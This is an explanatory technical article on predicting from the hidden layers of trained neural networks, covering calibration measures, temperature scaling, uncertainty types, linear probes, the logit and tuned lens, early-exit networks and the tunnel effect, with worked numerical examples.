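# Predicting from the hidden layers of a trained network: accuracy, calibration and uncertainty

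## What hidden layers, confidence and calibration are

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into a prediction through a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. The prediction normally comes from the last layer. The layers before it are called hidden layers, or intermediate layers, and a small classifier attached to one of them can make a prediction before the rest of the network has run.

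Engineers want such early answers because many inputs are easy, and stopping halfway through a network saves much of the computation. Researchers who study uncertainty want them because a hidden layer can preserve differences between inputs that later layers erase. Researchers ask three main questions about these predictions. Is a prediction from a hidden layer as accurate as the final output, which is the network's prediction after all its layers have run? Does the confidence of early predictions match how often they are right? Can engineers estimate the network's uncertainty from the numbers inside a hidden layer, without adding a component or training method for that purpose?

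### A classifier as a chain of layers

Take a small network with five layers that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses. A photograph of 32 by 32 coloured pixels enters as 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Call these numbers $x$, and let $f_1$ stand for the first layer's computation, $f_2$ for the second's, and so on. The network is then the chain

$$f(x) = f_5(f_4(f_3(f_2(f_1(x))))),$$

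or $f = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1$ for a network with $L$ layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple bend, for example replacing every negative number with zero. Training sets the weights. The numbers that come out of layer $\ell$, written $h_\ell(x)$, are that layer's features.

The last layer has one output for each class. From the features $h_4$ it computes $z = W h_4 + b$, where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ a short list of offsets. The three numbers in $z$ are the raw scores, or logits. They can be of any size, negative included, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

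$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a network gives a photograph scores of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 23.8, gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, here cat, and that probability, 0.84, is its confidence. Because of the exponential, a two-point lead in score makes cat more than seven times as probable as dog.

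Nothing in this arithmetic is special to the last layer. Any rule that turns the features of one layer into a prediction is a readout, and a readout on the third layer would take $h_3$, compute three scores of its own and apply the same softmax. (One can train such a readout on a finished network, or train the whole network with several readouts from the start.)

A language model fits the same picture with far more classes. It predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, so every token in its vocabulary is a class. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the computation as a running sum. For each position in the text the model keeps a vector, known as the residual stream, and each layer adds two updates to it:

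$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The attention update brings in information from other positions in the text, while the feed-forward update works on one position alone. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by an output matrix with one row per token, and applies softmax. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes for gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model in which 24 layers update a vector of 2,880 numbers. Its vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so the output matrix holds about 579 million weights. The vector has the same length at every depth, so the output matrix can also multiply the vector from an earlier layer, such as layer 10, though the result may not make sense there.

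### Calibration and how to measure it

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. The usual illustration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Perfect calibration means that

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

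where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence.

No finite test can check this equation directly, since two predictions rarely have exactly the same confidence. The standard workaround, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ groups of similar confidence, called bins, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over them. Each bin $B_m$ counts in proportion to its size:

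$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|.$$

Suppose the animal classifier makes 100 predictions, 60 with a confidence of 0.95 and 40 with a confidence of 0.65.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

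The ECE is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11. Confidence is above accuracy in both rows, so the classifier is overconfident. The ECE alone does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If 32 of the 40 less confident predictions were right instead of 24, their accuracy would be 0.80 against a confidence of 0.65, and the ECE with two bins would be 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.15. With all 100 predictions in one bin, the average confidence would be 0.83 and the accuracy 0.80. The ECE would then be only 0.03, because overconfidence in one group would cancel underconfidence in the other.

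Very small bins cause the opposite problem. If a bin holds ten predictions, each with a confidence of 0.75, its accuracy can be 0.7 or 0.8 but not 0.75, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier shows a gap of at least 0.05. Simulations in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) show that the bias of binned ECE is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that bins holding equal numbers of predictions give better estimates than bins of equal width. Equal-width bins do worse because networks tend to be very confident, so most predictions fall in the top bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that one or two bins typically contribute most of the total. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while other groups put equal numbers of predictions in each bin. An ECE of 0.04 in one paper and 0.05 in another is therefore weak evidence about which network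 is better calibrated, unless both papers binned their predictions in the same way.

A low ECE does not make a classifier useful either. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a readout ignores the photograph and always gives cat and dog a probability of 0.5 each, the base rate. It is right half the time and its confidence is 0.5, so its ECE is zero. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, use a case like this to make the point that calibration is always relative to some grouping of the inputs. The base-rate readout is calibrated over the collection as a whole. The strictest standard would require the correct probability for every photograph. ECE groups photographs by the readout's confidence, which puts it between these two standards.

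Two other measures distinguish the base-rate readout from a good one. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the readout gave the true class. The Brier score adds up, over all classes, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), and averages this sum over the examples. Lower is better for both. The base-rate readout has an NLL of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.5. A readout that gives one animal a probability of 0.9 on each photograph, and is right nine times in ten, also has an ECE of zero, but its NLL is 0.33 and its Brier score is 0.18.

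NLL and the Brier score are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that the expected score is best only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025, *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*). But both mix accuracy with calibration. A network can improve its NLL by being right more often while its ECE gets worse, so papers usually report several of these measures.

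### Correcting confidence, and ranking by it

The simplest way to fix poor calibration is temperature scaling. It divides all the raw scores by one positive number $T$ before the softmax, so the corrected confidence is the largest entry of $\text{softmax}(z/T)$. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data, which are labelled examples not used in training. A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a $T$ below 1 spreads them apart. With $T = 2$, the scores 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "cat" drops from 0.84 to 0.63. Dividing by $T$ keeps the scores in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

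On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image network from 16.53% to 1.26%. They suggested that the network becomes overconfident because, once it classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the NLL by raising its confidence in those answers, even beyond what is justified on new images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses temperature scaling to remove each model's general tendency towards too much or too little confidence, which can hide other differences in calibration between models.

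The 2017 finding that modern networks are overconfident no longer holds for all networks. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested recent image networks on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and found that confidence was lower than accuracy. One of these networks, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of the images and had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. When they tested on corrupted images, the benefit of temperature scaling shrank as the corruption grew. At the most severe of five levels, the ECE of a network named EVA was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. Such a difference between the training data and the data a network is later used on is called a distribution shift. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that good calibration on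 data like the training data is a weak guide to calibration under shift.

For some purposes only the order of the confidences matters. Someone who has time to check only ten answers out of a hundred wants the wrong answers to have the lowest confidences, whether those are 0.4 or 0.7. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of this ranking. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

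With right answers as the positive cases, the 72 right and 28 wrong answers in the table above make 2,016 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 768 pairs, and the two are tied in 960. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62. Changing every confidence of 0.95 to 0.80 and every 0.65 to 0.60 lowers the ECE from 0.11 to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.62, because the ranking stays the same.

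### Two kinds of uncertainty

A confidence of 0.5 can have two different causes. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that people disagree about whether it contains a cat or a dog, and a larger collection of equally blurred photographs would not remove this uncertainty. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too little similar data. Jimenez and Katzfuss give the example of a network that has learned only from cats and dogs and then receives a picture of a mouse. In their illustration, the ordinary network labels the mouse a cat. The picture is clear, and training on mice would remove the uncertainty.

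*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) defines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by comparing the network with the best possible predictor, which gives every label its true probability. The aleatoric part is the loss that even this predictor would have on an input. The epistemic part, called the regret, is the network's additional loss. Regret can't be computed when each image has a single label, so Paplhám and colleagues used datasets such as CIFAR-10H, in which many people labelled each image, and substituted the split of their votes for the true probabilities.

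The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring something more about each input can reduce "irreducible" uncertainty; for the blurred animal, that might mean taking a second photograph. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not aleatoric remains after any amount of data from the setting where the network operates, although a single observation of a different type would remove it. The size of epistemic uncertainty also depends on how one defines it. Suppose the evidence has ruled out all but two models, and each is certain of a different answer. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers use the two terms, points out that epistemic uncertainty is then very high if defined as disagreement and close to zero if defined by the number of models remaining.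 The terms are still useful if a paper makes clear what it measured.

### Unfamiliar inputs and neural collapse

The mouse is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike the training data. OOD detection is the task of using a score to separate such inputs from familiar ones, and researchers usually report the AUROC with the unfamiliar inputs as the positive cases. The standard baseline, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treats low softmax confidence as a sign that an input is OOD. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. That is far too high for inputs that contain no digit, but confidence still separated noise from digits fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits tended to get even higher confidence.

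A method that detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs well does not necessarily estimate epistemic uncertainty well. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by OOD detection and by how well they identified regret, and the two rankings were largely different. They attribute the difference to the tasks themselves, because the ideal OOD score depends only on how common an input is inside and outside the training distribution, not on the network's errors.

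Training itself can make unfamiliar inputs harder to spot. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image networks after they had stopped making mistakes on the training set. In the last hidden layer, the features of each class's training examples converged towards the class average. The averages moved to equal distances from their common centre and to equal angles from one another, which for three classes means 120 degrees apart. The weights of the last layer lined up with these averages, until the network in effect chose the class with the nearest average. They named this pattern neural collapse and found it in three families of networks on seven image datasets.

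Researchers associated neural collapse with better accuracy on new images and more resistance to deliberate tampering. It is a warning sign for uncertainty, though, because if the last hidden layer places every cat at nearly the same point, it may well place a mouse there too. When distinct inputs end up with nearly the same features, this is called feature collapse. Jimenez and Katzfuss treat the two kinds of collapse as related but distinct, and they use measurements of neural collapse to find an earlier layer in which the mouse still lies far from the cats.

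## Ways to read a prediction from a hidden layer

An earlier layer in which the mouse still lies far from the cats needs a readout before it can be used for prediction. Researchers mostly use one of five rules, which differ in what needs training and on which data. One of the rules alters the network itself.

### Linear probes

A linear probe copies the form of the network's own last layer. On layer $\ell$ it computes

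$$p = \text{softmax}(W_\ell h_\ell(x) + b_\ell),$$

where $W_\ell$ has one row per class and one column per feature, and $b_\ell$ has one offset per class. To fit it, an engineer freezes the network, runs labelled examples through it, and looks for the $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ with the lowest NLL on those labels. The network's weights receive no updates, so its final output stays exactly as it was.

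*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes to measure how well a linear rule could separate the classes at each depth of a network, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution, as it can for a probe with hidden layers of its own. Fitting is also fast because the features of a frozen network never change and one can save them. With ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, Alain and Bengio processed about 100 examples per second when they ran the network and about 6,000 when they read saved features from disk.

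For a layer with 1,024 features and a task with 100 classes, the probe needs 1,024 × 100 weights and 100 offsets, or 102,500 numbers. Layers in convolutional image networks can have many more features, because each filter slides across the image and produces a grid of numbers, one for each position. A layer in the middle of ResNet-50 has 1,024 grids of 14 by 14, or 200,704 features, so a probe on all of them would need about 20 million numbers for 100 classes. A probe that large takes up storage and can memorise its training examples.

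The usual way to shrink a probe on a convolutional layer is average pooling, which replaces each grid with its mean and brings the probe back to 102,500 parameters. The mean preserves how strongly a filter responded but not where in the image. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, kept some of the location information by shrinking each larger grid to 4 by 4, using a learned mixture of averages and maxima. This limited the network's growth from the added classifiers to about threefold at most, compared with up to 18 times without any reduction. For Inception v3, which has a layer with 426,320 features, Alain and Bengio picked 1,000 features at random and used the same ones for every image. One can also learn a projection to fewer features, though the projection matrix may be larger than the probe it is meant to shrink. All of these methods discard information, so a probe's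 low accuracy on an early convolutional layer may be due to the reduction rather than the layer.

### Nearest class means

The second rule needs averages but no training. For each class $c$, one computes the mean $\mu_c$ of the layer's features over labelled examples of that class. A new input then gets the class with the nearest mean:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_c \|h_\ell(x) - \mu_c\|.$$

This looks unlike a linear probe, but it is one. Expanding the squared distance gives $\|h\|^2 - 2\mu_c \cdot h + \|\mu_c\|^2$, and the first term is the same for every class, so the nearest mean is also the class with the highest score

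$$\mu_c \cdot h - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_c\|^2.$$

*From Link Prediction to Linear Community Detection* (2026) proves that choosing the class with the nearest prototype gives the same prediction as choosing the class with the highest linear score, whatever the prototypes are. A class's linear score is the dot product of the features with its prototype, minus half the prototype's squared length. Suppose the prototypes are class means, (2, 0) for cat and (0, 1) for dog, and a photograph has features (1, 1). The squared distances are 2 to cat and 1 to dog, and the linear scores are 0 for cat and 0.5 for dog, so both calculations choose dog.

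Because the class means fix every weight, the rule can't give less weight to a feature that varies widely within each class, as a trained probe can. This seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when the features are good. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) used a close variant, which scores each class by the dot product of the features with the class mean scaled to unit length. They report that it closely tracks trained linear readouts on image, language and audio networks. On ImageNet features from DINOv3 7B, a large image network, its accuracy was 85.5%. When they rotated each class's deviations from its mean at random, which left the means and the amount of spread unchanged, accuracy rose to 100%. The errors therefore came from examples that strayed towards the mean of a rival class, not from spread in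 other directions.

Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, applied the nearest-mean rule at every depth of image networks and of BERT, a language network. They measured mismatch, which is how often the rule disagrees with the network's own final output. On training images, mismatch is close to the rule's error rate because the network classifies almost all of them correctly. On new images the two can differ, since a disagreement may be the network's mistake. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports the rule's classification error, separately for training and test data.

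This readout's scores have no natural scale. Doubling every feature quadruples them, which pushes the softmax probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing any predicted class. The scores therefore need a temperature fitted on held-out data before they are read as probabilities. Some applications don't use probabilities. *Prototype Fusion* (2026), for example, computes unit-length class means at several layers from a labelled calibration set and uses them to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

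### The logit lens

In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist used a language model's own output matrix as the readout for its earlier layers, and named this the logit lens in the post *interpreting GPT*. With $\text{norm}$ for the model's final rescaling and $W_U$ for its output matrix, the readout is

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

Applying the network's own output layer to a hidden layer adds no weights to fit and needs no data. It doesn't work directly on a network such as ResNet-50, because the middle layers have 1,024 channels and the output layer takes 2,048.

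The post applied the lens to a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and hidden vectors of 1,600 numbers. The earliest layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. The guesses then converged on the final output, often well before the last layer. In one exception, the text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and the model predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top guess only in the last few layers.

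The running sum from the previous section explains why the lens can work at all. The final scores are

$$W_U \, \text{norm}\Bigl(h_\ell + \sum_{j > \ell} \Delta_j\Bigr),$$

where $\Delta_j$ is everything that layer $j$ adds. The logit lens sets all the remaining updates to zero. If they are small, little changes. But nothing forces them to be small, or forces the layers to share one set of coordinates. The post itself describes a hypothetical model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer first rotates the vector. The rotation would destroy no information, and yet the output matrix would produce gibberish at every layer but the last. Nonsense from the logit lens is therefore no evidence that a layer lacks the answer.

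Real models show this failure. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M the logit lens's top token was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens systematically favoured some tokens. Its average token probabilities differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

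Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied six models that make predictions from tables of data. Early layers predicted badly with the model's original output component (its decoder) but well when each layer had its own trained decoder, so the information was already there in a form the original decoder couldn't use. The problem persists in recent chat models. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three language models whether news articles were real or fake, with A and B as the possible answers. In the middle layers, the most probable token was often an ordinary word instead of A or B.

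### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues repaired the logit lens with a learned translation between a layer's coordinates and those of the last layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U \, \text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\bigr).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of the updates that the logit lens omits, and the square matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for changes between layers in how the network represents the same things. Training starts with $A_\ell$ equal to the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ equal to zero, which makes the tuned lens the same as the logit lens.

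The training target is the model's own final output. The correct next token plays no part. With $p$ for the final distribution over tokens and $q$ for the lens's, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v},$$

which is zero only when the two agree. Any suitable text will do, since no one has to label it. Belrose and colleagues used text from validation sets, held out from the models' training, and took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each. The resulting lens had much less bias than the logit lens and a lower NLL across the models they tested. A lens fitted on LLaMA 13B also worked about as well on Vicuna, a chat model derived from it, as a lens fitted on Vicuna directly.

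A probe learns to predict the truth from a layer, while a tuned lens learns to predict what the network will output. If the final output is wrong or overconfident on some kind of question, a perfectly fitted tuned lens would be too.

The lens keeps the model's output matrix, which greatly reduces the number of parameters to fit in language models. For gpt-oss-20b, whose hidden vectors have 2,880 entries, $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ have 8.3 million parameters per layer, compared with 579 million for a new output matrix. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new matrix for each layer took considerably more steps and often gave worse predictions.

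### Exits trained with the network

The four readouts so far leave the network alone. The alternative is to build classifiers into several layers and train everything together, on a weighted sum of their losses:

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n L_n,$$

where $L_n$ is the loss at exit $n$ and exit $N$ is the final output. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, did this with small side branches, some of which had convolutional layers of their own. Kaya and colleagues attached six classifiers, at points where the network had done roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its computation. During training they raised the weight of each exit from 0.01 to its share of the computation, so the earliest exits always counted least.

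Training exits together with the network changes the layers beneath them, which can lower final accuracy. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, added a single exit to a ResNet, weighted it equally with the final output, and saw final accuracy fall by up to 7%. They suspect that the exit makes early layers compute features that are useful immediately and lose information that later layers need. Their design, MSDNet, links each layer directly to all later ones, so that later layers can bypass the exit's features. It also keeps a coarse version of the image at every depth, because classification needs coarse features, which ordinary networks compute only near the end.

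| Readout at layer $\ell$ | Class scores | Data for fitting | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | $W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ | Labelled examples | 102,500 |
| Nearest class mean | $\mu_c \cdot h_\ell - \frac{1}{2}\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$ | Labelled examples | 102,400 (averages) |
| Logit lens | $W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$ | None | 0 |
| Tuned lens | $W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$ | Unlabelled inputs | 1,049,600 |
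| Linear exit, joint training | $W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ | Labelled training set | 102,500, plus the whole network |

The counts in the table are for a network with 1,024 features at every layer and 100 classes. In this network the tuned lens is ten times the size of a probe. It is much smaller than a probe only when the vocabulary is much larger than the vector.

Joint training produces a different network, so its results don't show what an already trained network can do. Kaya and colleagues tried exits on both frozen and jointly trained networks, using Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class image collection. Their original Wide ResNet had an accuracy of 60.3%. Its best exit reached 54.6% with the network frozen and 62.2% after joint training. Someone who saw only the second exit figure could wrongly conclude that a hidden layer of the original network was more accurate than its final output.

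*How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) compared the strategies more widely. On ImageNet, with a small vision transformer limited to a quarter of the full computation, exits on the frozen network were right on 10.2% of images and jointly trained exits on 36.4%. At full computation, the frozen network did better, with 71.6% against 68.4% for joint training. On the smaller CIFAR-100, joint training did at least as well even at full computation, perhaps because the extra exits reduce overfitting there. Training the network alone first and then everything together gave 35.9% on ImageNet at a quarter of the computation and 71.2% at full computation, close to the better figure in each case. The BranchyNet paper describes this mixed strategy, starting from a trained network's weights and then optimising all exits jointly, although Kubaty and colleagues present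 the strategy as new and list BranchyNet among the networks with separately trained exits.

### Which data to fit a readout on

Fitting a probe on the same examples that trained the network is convenient but risky. Parker (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some degree of neural collapse in most hidden layers, typically more in deeper layers. New examples may not cluster as tightly as the training examples, so the classes can be easier to separate when the probe is fitted than when it is used.

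An example with one feature shows how this affects confidence. Suppose the training cats lie around +1 and the training dogs around −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, while new photographs centre on the same points with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the spreads follow a bell curve and the animals are equally common, the correct probability of "cat" at feature value $h$ is $1/(1+e^{-wh})$ with $w = 2/\sigma^2$. The correct weight $w$ is therefore 200 for the training photographs and about 5.6 for the new ones. For a new photograph with $h = -0.2$, the probe fitted on training photographs gives "dog" a probability of practically 1, but the correct probability is 0.75. Both weights put the boundary at zero, so either probe is right on about 95% of new photographs, but the one fitted on training photographs is almost always certain.

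In this example, a temperature of 36, fitted on held-out photographs, would repair the damage completely. With many features it may not, because a temperature shrinks all the weights by the same factor and can't shrink only those that rely on a feature that was clean only in training.

When a model reads a table of labelled rows and then predicts the labels of new ones, its features for the labelled rows already contain their labels. Balef and colleagues therefore fitted their probes on rows they had withheld from that table.

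Choosing the layer also uses up data. Someone who fits a probe on each of twelve layers and reports the best test score has used the test set to choose the layer. Uselis and Oh (2025) found in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* that earlier layers often work better under distribution shift. They used separate data to fit the probes, choose the layer and compute the final score. In one of their two settings, however, they fitted the probes on the network's own training set and chose the layer with labelled examples from the shifted data. The accuracies from that setting apply to someone who has such examples, and they are little evidence of whether the probes' confidence is reliable.

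Held-out labels are often scarce, and 102,500 numbers are a lot to learn from 5,000 images. Class means need less data because each is just an average, which is one reason they are popular when each class has only a few examples.

### Information the network does not use

A probe's success depends partly on the probe's own training. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small, untrained network for handwritten digits. Its layers were random, yet probes on them reduced the test error from 8% to 2%. The network could not yet recognise digits, so it could not have been using those features to do so.

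A linear probe measures what a linear rule can extract from a layer, not how much information the layer contains. Each layer computes its features from the previous layer's, so later layers can't contain more information about the class than earlier ones, yet probes usually do better on later layers. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file as raw code. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize a lion. A larger readout may extract more than a linear one. When Kubaty and colleagues gave the exits of a frozen vision transformer an extra layer and more units, accuracy at the lowest budget rose by 7.6 points.

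Someone who wants to know what a language model has worked out by layer 10 needs evidence that the model uses what the readout finds. Belrose and colleagues trained their lens to match the model's final output partly to keep it from learning things the model had not. They also found that erasing the directions in the hidden vector that most affected the lens tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's own output. Someone who only wants a good prediction, or a warning about the mouse, doesn't need this evidence. Jimenez and Katzfuss use their probabilistic skip connections for this second purpose.

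### Cutting the network short or reading alongside

A network can stop at layer $\ell$ and return the prediction read there, without running the remaining layers. Uselis and Oh choose a layer for their classifiers and keep only the network up to that layer. BranchyNet instead decides where to stop for each input, using a rule based on confidence. On one ResNet, this made predictions 1.9 times as fast on average but lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 79.2%.

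One can also run the whole network and read a prediction from a hidden layer along the way. This saves no computation, but it gives both an early and a final prediction for the same input, which one can compare or combine. Most studies of language models do this. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* uses the tuned lens to track the probability of the final answer across the layers of five models, and Singh and colleagues obtain the hidden vectors of every layer from a single pass.

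Reading alongside adds anywhere from a trivial to a substantial amount of computation and memory. Kaya and colleagues' six classifiers barely changed the number of operations per image, but they raised the number of weights in a VGG-16 network from 21.2 to 26.8 million. In gpt-oss-20b, multiplying one hidden vector by the output matrix takes 579 million multiplications, so reading all 24 layers takes about 13.9 billion for each token. A question with two possible answers needs only two rows of that matrix, or 5,760 multiplications per layer. When stopping early, checking every layer against the full vocabulary uses up part of the computation that stopping was supposed to save.

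## Whether a hidden layer predicts as accurately as the final output

Predicting from a hidden layer saves computation, but the prediction has to be accurate enough to use. Deeper layers usually predict better on the kind of data the network was trained on, although accuracy often stops rising long before the last layer. On different kinds of data, an earlier layer can do better than the last one. Predicting early is harder in text generation than in either of these cases, because a language model's mistakes become part of its later input.

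### Why accuracy rises with depth and then flattens

In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues fitted a linear probe to every layer of several image networks and looked for the first layer whose probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. In VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, this was layer 7. In ResNet-34, which has 34 layers, it was layer 20 on CIFAR-10 and layer 29 on CIFAR-100.

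A linear probe can only separate classes with flat boundaries. In an early layer, the features of cats and dogs are so mixed that no flat boundary separates them well. Each further layer rearranges the features, and the probe's accuracy rises as the classes become easier to separate. Once a flat boundary separates them, later layers can improve the probe's accuracy only slightly.

Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. In VGG-19's tunnel, the examples of each class drew closer together and the class centres moved apart, until the features varied in only about as many directions as there were classes. This resembles the neural collapse that Papyan and colleagues found in the last hidden layer, but begins much earlier in the network.

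The network's original output layer still needs the tunnel, even though a probe on layer 7 can predict about as accurately without those last twelve layers. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values from before training, accuracy fell sharply.

The length of the tunnel depends on the network and the task. In plain fully connected networks, the tunnel began at layer 4 whatever the depth, so adding layers only lengthened it. Having more classes shortened it. A large network with few classes therefore has the longest tunnel.

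Accuracy on familiar data doesn't always peak at the last layer. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) divides VGG-19 and a vision transformer into five blocks each and tests readouts at different depths on CIFAR-10. Accuracy typically peaked with the top one or two blocks removed. Using the last layer instead clearly lowered accuracy for the transformer and had a smaller effect for VGG-19. Uselis and Oh, who used linear probes, found that accuracy on familiar data peaked at or near the last hidden layer. Predicting from a layer slightly before the end may therefore lose no accuracy on familiar data, but these results don't show that a much earlier layer would do as well.

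### Right answers that later layers change

Average accuracy can hide what happens to individual inputs. Kaya and colleagues say that a network overthinks an input when one of its early exits already gives the right answer. Overthinking is wasteful if the final output is also right, since the remaining layers weren't needed, and destructive if the final output is wrong. In their image networks, at least one early exit was right for up to about 95% of all inputs, and for up to about half of the inputs that the final output got wrong.

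The second figure overstates how accurate the hidden layers are. Suppose a network is right on 60 of 100 images, and at least one of its six exits is right on 20 of the other 40. Someone who always knew which exit to trust would get 80 right. But no single exit has to get more than 60 right, because each one also gets some images wrong that the final output gets right. With only two classes, the figure overstates accuracy even more, because any exit that disagrees with a wrong final answer is right, even if only by chance.

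On Tiny ImageNet, Kaya and colleagues fitted exits to four frozen networks. The best exit was more accurate than the final output only in VGG-16, by 59.3% to 58.6%. It was less accurate in MobileNet (58.3% against 59.3%) and ResNet-56 (50.1% against 53.9%), and the gap was larger still in the Wide ResNet. To avoid destructive overthinking, an engineer needs a way to tell which inputs an earlier exit gets right and the final output gets wrong.

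### New classes and harder tasks

Masarczyk and colleagues also trained probes on the layers of CIFAR-10 networks to classify ten CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had never seen. Probe accuracy fell inside the tunnel, and in most experiments it was highest at the last layer before the tunnel. The tunnel compresses features to separate the original ten classes, which discards differences that would separate the new ones.

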